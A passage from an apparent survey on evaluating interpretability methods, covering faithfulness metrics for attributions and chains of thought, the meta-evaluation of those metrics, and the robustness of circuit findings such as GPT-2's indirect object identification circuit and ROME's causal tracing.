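*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* offers a more general procedure, MetaQuantus, which tests a metric by disturbing either the input or the network's parameters. If the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class, the metric should give similar scores and keep the explanation methods in the same order. If it is large enough to change the class, the scores should change and get worse. Four numbers between 0 and 1 record how well the metric meets these expectations, and their average is its final score.

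None of the ten metrics in the comparison scored close to 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Pixel-Flipping, which replaces pixels in order of relevance, scored highest at 0.698, and Faithfulness Correlation scored lowest at 0.480. After small disturbances, Faithfulness Correlation kept an explanation method at the same rank only about a third of the time (0.342 when the input changed and 0.329 when the parameters changed). The experiment compared three explanation methods, so ordering them at random would also have preserved about a third of the ranks.

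Another of the ten metrics, Complexity, measures only how widely a heat map spreads its relevance. Its ranking of the explanation methods stayed exactly the same after every small disturbance, and its final score of 0.562 was higher than Faithfulness Correlation's. Nobody proposes Complexity as a measure of faithfulness, and a completely wrong heat map can have an excellent Complexity score. The paper warns against treating consistency as evidence of validity.

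The expectation that large disturbances should lower a metric's score is questionable when the metric is supposed to measure faithfulness. MetaQuantus recomputes the explanation for the disturbed network, and that explanation can be accurate even though the network is scrambled. If it is accurate, a valid metric should not score it lower.

### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, wanted to know whether metrics could pick out the better of two explanations. They had found that metrics contradicted one another even on short texts. For a one-line film review that praised "a cop story", one metric ranked LIME's explanation best of four and sufficiency ranked it worst. They defined the *diagnosticity* of a metric F as the probability that F prefers explanation u to explanation v, given that u is more faithful:

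D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this probability requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful, which is what the metrics are supposed to establish. Chan and colleagues got around this by pairing an explanation from a real attribution method with one that gave every word a random importance. Only the real explanation depends on the model, so it is very likely to be more faithful. They also proved that if the probability of a pair being in the wrong order is below ε, the resulting error in diagnosticity is also below ε.

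They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of two models and three datasets. On average, comprehensiveness rated the real explanation above the random one in about 76% of pairs, and sufficiency did so in about 74%. A metric that checks whether deleting the single most important word changes the model's decision did so in only 8% to 10%. Deleting one word seldom changes the decision, so both explanations usually got the same score, and a tie counted as a failure.

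The proof limits the damage from wrongly labelled pairs, but it doesn't cover the choice of pairs. Suppose that method A is really more faithful than method B, and that a metric gives them these typical scores:

| Explanation | True faithfulness | Metric's typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A researcher tests the metric on 100 pairs. Half compare A with a random explanation, and half compare B with a random explanation. Scores vary from text to text, and the real explanation scores higher in 90 pairs, so the metric's estimated diagnosticity is 0.9. The metric also wrongly ranks B above A, but this error doesn't affect the estimate because none of the 100 pairs compares A with B.

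Researchers mostly use these metrics to choose between real methods, but the test doesn't cover that comparison. The experiment showed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency usually distinguish an explanation from noise. Chan and colleagues nevertheless recommended always adopting the two scores, and a year later Zhao and Aletras cited the study when they described them as effective in capturing faithfulness.

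Zhao and Aletras's own results were much less favourable. They ran the same test on rescaled versions of the scores, with five attribution methods and four datasets, two of which Chan and colleagues had also used. Comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349. Their gentler versions of the two metrics, which blank out parts of each word's representation, reached 0.529 and 0.462. Several differences could explain the gap. The rescaled scores count any rise in the model's confidence as zero, which makes ties more likely. Chan and colleagues had also included LIME and another method that finds important words by deleting words, which the metrics also do, whereas Zhao and Aletras used no such method. A diagnosticity figure therefore applies to a particular implementation of a metric, tested on a particular dataset with a particular set of attribution methods.

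### Inflating a score on purpose

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tested whether this holds for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They put a wrapper around an ordinary text classifier and trained a detector inside it to tell apart whole texts, rationales on their own, and texts with the rationale removed. This is fairly easy because fragments don't look like normal writing. Whole texts still go to the original classifier. The wrapper sets the confidence in the predicted class to zero when the detector finds the rationale missing, and to one when it finds only the rationale.

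On film reviews, the wrapped classifier made equally accurate predictions and kept the same highlights, but its comprehensiveness scores rose sharply.

| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness without wrapper | Comprehensiveness with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights on the wrapped classifier scored far better than LIME on the original classifier. Sufficiency improved less, because the original classifier was already confident when given only the rationale.

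The score correctly measures how much confidence the wrapped classifier loses when the rationale is missing. But people want to know how the classifier handles whole reviews, which in the wrapped version is unrelated to how it handles fragments. The experiment doesn't suggest that anyone has inflated published scores in this way, but two models trained in good faith may also respond differently to fragments, which makes it risky to compare their scores. Comparing several attribution methods on one ordinary model is safer. Hsia and colleagues mainly criticised the use of these scores as a benchmark. They consider it legitimate to optimise a benchmark within its rules, so higher scores on a good benchmark should require better explanations.

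Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a metric meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer in the choice of highlighted words. EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on texts with random words missing, to predict the correct label from the highlighted words. If its accuracy is much lower than the classifier's, the highlights are suspect. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review most typical of the predicted label in the training data, and used no information about the classifier except that label. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, against 92.5% for the classifier, within the 10% drop they had set as the limit.

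### Explanations written in words

Language models can explain their answers in prose, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Random text is no use for testing metrics on these explanations because it doesn't read like an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead made pairs of explanations by changing the facts a model works from. They give one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. For the Berlin copy, an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful and one that mentions London is not. Both explanations are fluent and support the same answer, so telling them apart is a harder and more realistic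 test than telling real explanations from random text.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models. Random guessing would score 0.5, and no metric was significantly better than that in every measurement. The most dependable was Paraphrasing, which rewords the start of the reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same. It scored above 0.5 in all eight measurements, but by a statistically significant margin in only five. No metric significantly beat 0.5 on questions requiring several steps of reasoning. Results also varied between models. Filler Tokens, which replaces the reasoning with dots and measures the effect on the answer, scored 0.824 for one model on a fact-checking task and 0.280 for the other. Further tests with models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

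Ties again make some metrics look worse than they are. Two metrics that can give only a few scores had diagnosticities between 0 and 0.08. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced Filler Tokens to a yes-or-no verdict, its diagnosticity fell from 0.824 to 0.008. A score near zero here means the metric couldn't separate the two explanations, so 0.5 isn't the right comparison for it.

The labels are also reliable only if the false fact changed the model as intended. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava supplied the false fact in the prompt, then tested whether the altered model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but it did so less than half the time on a task about analogies between cities and countries, so many of the explanations labelled faithful on that second task may not have been faithful. CC-SHAP,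 which compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation, scored 0.939 on the analogy task for one model's chains of thought and 0.318 for the other's, but these scores are little evidence of how well the metric works.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared faithfulness metrics without using labels. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, used one metric to select the most and least faithful, trained the model on this selection, and checked whether its scores on other metrics also rose. If the metrics measured the same property, the scores should rise together.

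Four of the metrics corrupt the reasoning and check how the answer changes. Training on one of these raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions, where chance would give about 36. A different kind of metric removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. Training on it more reliably raised scores on metrics that don't change the parameters, in 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 cases respectively. Sun and colleagues conclude that the corruption metrics measure related but distinct properties, and that an improvement on one can be misleading.

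Even when the scores rose together, this is weak evidence that they are valid. The corruption metrics measure how much confidence the model loses in its original answer, so training that only made the model more confident would leave room for larger drops on all of them. Developers face the same problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes that Anthropic wrote in the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

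### What researchers call ground truth

An explanation's validity would be easier to test with a correct explanation to compare it against, and many papers report having one. But "ground truth" can refer to at least four things, and agreement with each supports a different claim.

| Reference answer | Origin | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mechanism | Researchers build or train a model to compute in a chosen way | The method recovers that mechanism in that model |
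| Answer inferred from the task | Researchers work out what a sensible solution would use | The explanation points to what the model should be using |
| Human rationale | Annotators mark the evidence for the correct label | People would find the explanation plausible |
| Earlier circuit | A previous study found it by patching or ablation | The new method agrees with the old one |

Human rationales are the kind of ground truth least connected to the model. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022), in its survey of evaluation methods, describes such rationales as "ground truth" and "golden explanations", citing the ERASER benchmark as an example. It adds that one can only assume that people are able to annotate without bias. Even unbiased annotations wouldn't show why the model made its prediction, because annotators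 mark why a review *is* positive, and the model may have called it positive for some other reason.

For images, the ground truth inferred from the task is usually the outline of the object. The Pointing Game metric checks whether the most relevant pixel in a heat map lies inside that outline. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate heat map will highlight the water and fail. When the object fills most of the picture, almost any heat map will pass, including inaccurate ones. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* suggests that this is why such metrics hardly reacted to large disturbances in its experiments. It also warns that in artificial datasets, where researchers choose the informative features, the network may not use those features as intended. The inference is stronger when only one object in each picture predicts the label, since an accurate network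 must then be using something about that object, but it still doesn't show which of the object's pixels matter.

Mechanistic interpretability papers often evaluate new methods against circuits found in earlier work. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced an automatic method for finding circuits and assessed it partly by how well it recovered circuits that other researchers had found by hand. This is a reasonable way to check that a faster method reproduces known results. But if the new method includes a part that the old circuit lacks, the comparison doesn't show whether the new method made an error or the old study missed something. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because two methods that both patch one part at a time will tend to miss the same redundant pathways.

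### From planted mechanisms to trained models

Planted mechanisms are the only one of the four references that researchers know without relying on an explanation method. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a short program into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the resulting network, one part marks every x and an attention head averages the marks. Because Tracr sets the parameters from the program instead of training them, researchers know how the network computes its answer, and an explanation that assigns the averaging to another part is wrong.

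Networks from Tracr look unlike trained ones. Most of their parameters are zero, and each program variable has its own place in the activations, whereas trained networks seem to store many concepts in overlapping form. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, was meant to narrow this difference by training networks to follow a circuit the researchers chose. During training, the researchers copy one part's activations from one run into another and adjust the network until its output changes as the circuit predicts. They also train the network to ignore replaced activations outside the circuit. The resulting parameters look more natural, but the researchers know the mechanism less directly, because their evidence that the network follows the circuit comes from interventions. Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations could pass such tests even in tiny networks.

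Suppose a method recovers the planted circuit in every InterpBench network. We can infer that it would also recover the mechanism in an ordinary language model only if we assume that the ordinary model resembles the planted ones in whatever makes the method work. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because InterpBench deliberately removes the influence of everything outside the circuit, whereas ordinary models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. Early experiments with image classifiers also provide a little direct evidence against it. Tomsett and colleagues generated pictures by fixed rules so that they would know the true heat maps, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't reflect what they later found with more complex models and datasets.

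Supporters of planted mechanisms can reply that a failure is informative even if a success isn't. If a method can't find a mechanism in a small network designed to be clear, researchers can no longer claim without qualification that it recovers the mechanisms of neural networks. Similarly, if a faithfulness score misranks circuits when the right one is known, as has happened on InterpBench, a high score alone can't show that a circuit is correct. This reply is sound for general claims, but a narrower claim may survive because the failure could come from something peculiar to the artificial network. For instance, a method that relies on statistical patterns in trained parameters might fail on a Tracr network and still work on a language model. Researchers using it would then need to say which property of trained networks it depends on and show that the models they study have it.

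Planted tests are more useful when they include properties that make ordinary models hard to explain. A researcher could plant the redundant refusal mechanism described earlier, in which either of two parts can trigger a refusal on its own. If a method found only one part, its developers couldn't dismiss the failure as a quirk of the artificial network, because real language models are known to contain this kind of redundancy.

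## Faithfulness of circuits: the indirect object identification case

Planted mechanisms such as those in InterpBench show how a method performs on artificial networks. In ordinary language models, the most studied circuit is the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The researchers who found it reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance on this task, and tests over the next four years have clarified what that number means.

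### The task and the circuit

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, and researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model does it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

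A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes what one part of the model sends to another only along chosen routes.

| Heads | Role in the circuit |
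|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that a name has appeared before and pass on the position of its first occurrence |
| Previous token heads and induction heads | Supply the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Push against the name they attend to |
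| Backup name movers | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The paper gives the figure as 1.1% because it counts pairs of a head and a position in the sentence, and each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions.

Some of the evidence for these roles does not rely on a faithfulness score. When Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover would output if it attended fully to one name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the signals from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers' attention to the repeated name increased.

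The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. A middle sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand how the model processes these sentences. The result is still good evidence for duplicate detection, because these sentences played no part in finding the circuit.

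### Three criteria and their results

Wang and colleagues set three criteria because they wanted more than a list of heads with plausible roles. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is ablated.

A *faithful* circuit performs about as well as the model, meaning the gap between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. Here the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of that score.

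A *complete* circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. To test this, the researchers remove the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model and check whether |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every choice of K. The refusal circuit "A and C" described earlier would fail this test, because without A the circuit never refuses but the model still does.

A *minimal* circuit has no unnecessary heads. For every head, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing the head along with K gives clearly different performance from removing K alone.

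An unexpected result prompted the completeness criterion. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when any set K of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The researchers couldn't test every K, so they sampled. Random sets and sets consisting of one whole class of heads gave small gaps in performance. A search that built K one head at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. Every head met the minimality criterion, though the effect of some was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

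A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the full circuit: its gap from the model was 0.1, compared with 0.46. But knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Judging the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore favor the one that leaves out heads the model can fall back on.

Wang and colleagues reported most of these problems themselves. They write in the abstract that their criteria support the explanation but also point to gaps in it, and in the introduction that the circuit fails the most challenging tests. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They also left the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention heads, running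 normally in every experiment. The model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are ablated, so the 26 heads reach 87% only when MLPs that the circuit doesn't explain are also running.

### What the 87% depends on

The score compares the circuit's logit difference with the model's:

score = 100 × F(C) / F(M)

The numerator depends on what replaces the excluded heads' activations. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice. Averaging removes what varies between these sentences, such as which name a head passes on, and keeps what stays the same, including the information that a name should come next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between two names when the rest of the model already indicates that a name comes next. Setting the excluded activations to zero would also remove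 that information, and the circuit would have to supply it.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven circuit studies and reports that no two used the same procedure. It then retests the GPT-2 circuit, changing the procedure in ways that might seem unimportant.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads outside it | Much higher |
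| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence, not only at those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and average those | Much higher |

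The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%.

A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the model's does, so it isn't a better result. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%. This concerned them because that version of the test most closely matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had described their circuit as a set of connections at specified positions.

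These changes also affect which circuit a search will find. Miller and colleagues showed this with the Tracr network that computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every text. This connection counts as part of the circuit if the test is to set it to zero, which breaks the network, but not if the test is to replace its signal with the one from another text, which changes nothing. An earlier study had defined the correct circuit by the first test but searched for it with algorithms based on the second, and all three algorithms appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same test for both steps, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task, and that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit.

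Miller and colleagues also found that the score varied enormously between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that such extremes are largely harmless. If the model's logit difference between the two names is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the score is 10,100%, although the two differ by only one logit. In their experiments on this task and two others, extreme scores usually came from sentences where the model's preference was close to zero. This answers the complaint about outliers but doesn't affect Miller and colleagues' other results, since the choice of ablation also changes the score for sentences where the model has a strong preference.

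### One circuit or several

Several circuits can pass the same test, even when the test is fixed. Méloux and colleagues give figures for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could look for "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately.

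Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation to every neuron. That makes over 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved as each algorithm required under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

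The median number of interpreted circuits rose with network size, from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, which had only five neurons per hidden layer. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation.

These networks are very different from GPT-2, and Méloux and colleagues say the problem may not carry over to language models. They add that anyone who believes it disappears in larger models needs to show why. They also consider the pragmatic view described earlier, that any of these circuits may be good enough if it helps predict or control the network.

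In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry less about differences between circuits. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of tokens, using rare tokens for some circuits and common tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the search had found different members of a family of interchangeable circuits. When they trained small networks to use two mechanisms, the same tests detected the difference.

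This result comes from a copying task, and variation in wording seems to matter more in the indirect object task. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates activate different circuits in GPT-2 small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested seven pairs of task variants on the same model, which differed, for example, in the number of people or the sentence structure. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits remained faithful on the other variant, and in the seventh neither did. An explanation that holds for 15 templates may therefore not hold for indirect object identification in general.

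A high faithfulness score also does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism. The same paper searched for one circuit in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where 1 matches the full model. Circuits found on one task alone failed on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two single-task circuits.

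### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits as well as to describe them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the worse of two circuits of equal size can get the higher score. They suspected that it could because ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. One circuit may do better than another with these changed inputs even though it matches the model less closely, an effect they call context distortion.

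They measured every circuit in two ways. The faithfulness score F is based on KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token are from the model's, and they computed it on 100 prompts. The behavioural score Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the model's own, including its mistakes. (For one task, Q is instead the share of correct answers.) For a pair in which circuit B has the higher Q and circuit W the lower, the score *misranks* the pair if

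Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Geng and colleagues ran four automatic search methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) on four language-model tasks, including indirect object identification. The main comparison used resampling, which replaces the excluded signals with those from another prompt. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half of the untied pairs, so faithfulness was informative but far from dependable.

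The results for indirect object identification alone also include comparisons with the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which matched 99% of the model's answers.

| Search method | Average match with the model's answers | Misranked pairs of found circuits, resampling | Misranked against the published circuit, resampling | Misranked against the published circuit, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 90.5% | 119 of 435 | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
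| EAP-IG | 98.1% | 121 of 435 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| ACDC | 94.7% | 106 of 435 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Edge-SP | 85.6% | 41 of 435 | 0 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

With resampling, the score always ranked the published circuit correctly against circuits from three of the methods. Geng and colleagues found that the score got most of the same comparisons wrong when they computed it with averages, the general kind of replacement that Wang and colleagues had used.

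These failures are less serious than they sound, partly because most of the losses were small. Across the four tasks, the median misranked pair under resampling differed by 0.67 percentage points in Q. Each circuit answered 100 prompts three times with different replacement signals, so for a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers in 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more.

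Second, Q is also a measure of behaviour, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. They computed Q with resampling too, so both tests used replaced inputs. When the score also uses resampling, a misranked pair means that two behavioural measures disagree. When it uses averages, some of the disagreement must come from the difference between the two kinds of replacement, which Miller and colleagues had already shown to matter. The study therefore shows that a better score needn't mean a closer match even to the model's answers, but it can't show which circuit is closer to the mechanism.

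To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs, half from language models and half from InterpBench. They chose only pairs in which Q differed by at least half a point and the misranking occurred on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the model's original signals on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 combinations. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a single combination that corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

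This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks first. It doesn't provide a better score, because the search looked for combinations that put the right circuit first, and in practice nobody would know which circuit was right. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself, which is why Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis.

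Their data also support the original circuit. When they replaced 5% of its 963 connections with an equal number chosen at random, the match with the model's answers fell from 99% to about 95%. Replacing 20% lowered it to 66%. The published connections are therefore far better than a random selection, even if other circuits do nearly as well.

### Varying every setting at once

Miller and colleagues mostly varied one choice at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven together to see whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way if a regulator asked them to. The choices included the search objective, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the wording of the prompts, and every option came from a published implementation. Mahale tested GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification.

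A fixed program summarized each circuit in a short statement of where most of it lies in the network (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required threshold. Two of the resulting statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

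Mahale regards these two statements as contradictory. They would be if both were meant to describe the whole mechanism, but each may describe a different part. Wang and colleagues' circuit has several steps, and the name mover heads that complete it are in the last few layers. A search that keeps only a handful of connections could plausibly find those heads and little else, while one that keeps thousands will include much of the earlier processing.

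Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and comparing only circuits of equal size lowered the rate of disagreement from 73.2% to 27.5%. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 42.3% of the time, so the search methods were finding something real about the model. Without the adjustment for size, the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones, which Mahale attributes to mixing sizes. When Mahale also removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, 27.1% of equal-sized pairs still disagreed.

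Some of the remaining disagreement may come from circuits that no careful analyst would publish. Just over half of the 7,561 statements came from settings that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. A circuit of ten connections can be important enough to pass that test even if it can't do the task alone. Average accuracy was as low as 51% at some circuit sizes, about the same as guessing between the two names. But using the same metric for everyone reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%, so comprehensiveness isn't the whole explanation.

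Mahale considered the objection that the circuits might be interchangeable, like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and whether one circuit got a sentence right barely predicted whether another did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.015. This shows that the circuits can't replace one another sentence by sentence. It is weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms, since two damaged copies of one mechanism could also fail on different sentences.

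The study covers one model and one task. Mahale plans to repeat it on Pythia-160m and has fixed in advance what would count as a replication. For now, the 73.2% applies to this grid of settings on GPT-2 small and may be quite different elsewhere.

### Which sentences the evidence supports

| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "With the other heads replaced by averages over three-name sentences, these 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on 15 templates." | Supported. Wang and colleagues measured exactly this. |
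| "GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, and late heads copy the other one." | Well supported on these templates by path patching, the copying calculation and the prediction about doubled names. |
| "The circuit is 87% faithful." | Incomplete without the type of ablation, the units ablated and the method of averaging. |
| "The circuit contains everything the model uses for the task." | False. The search for gaps in completeness found large ones, and the model also needs its MLPs. |
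| "This is how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects." | Too broad. Circuits from one form of the task often fail on another. |
| "Circuit X has a higher faithfulness score, so it is closer to the mechanism." | Unsupported. A higher score doesn't guarantee even a closer match to the model's answers. |

Wang and colleagues open the original paper's discussion by claiming to have "isolated, understood and validated" a set of heads, but a few paragraphs later they list components that they don't understand. A reader of the whole paper would learn about most of the gaps. However, later papers often refer simply to "the IOI circuit", as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, and someone who sees the result only in that form can't know that it depends on 15 templates and one kind of ablation.

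## Causal explanation: located facts, patched subspaces and aligned variables

The indirect object circuit is a list of attention heads and their roles. Other studies make more specific claims, such as which layers store a fact, which direction in a layer's activations carries a piece of information, or which algorithm a model runs. Their evidence comes from interventions, so it is stronger than evidence from a probe. But an intervention directly shows only that a change was sufficient to produce an output.

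In the earlier example of redundant refusal pathways, copying part A into a harmless run was enough to cause a refusal, but the model could also refuse without A, and copying part B would also have worked. Similarly, changing a model's output by altering one layer doesn't show that the model normally relies on that layer, or that it is the only layer where an alteration would have the same effect.

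### Where a model keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The probabilities below come from an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

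1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the saved activations at one token, in one layer or a few neighbouring layers.

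The tracing effect is the probability in the third run minus the probability in the second. If restoring some layer raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461, or half of what the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where the saved activations are enough to recover the fact.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one activation at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs seemed responsible, since restoring their output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers froze the MLPs in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. This is some evidence that the later MLPs were necessary for that recovery.

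Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reads the end of its name. To test this, they developed ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP's output matrix so that, for example, the activations for "Space Needle" produce "Paris". After such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on 96.4% of reworded prompts. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found its largest effects. They concluded that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

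That comparison averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues repeated it fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J (6 billion parameters). If a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored, editing each fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effects are largest. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero.

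| Information used to predict an edit's success | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

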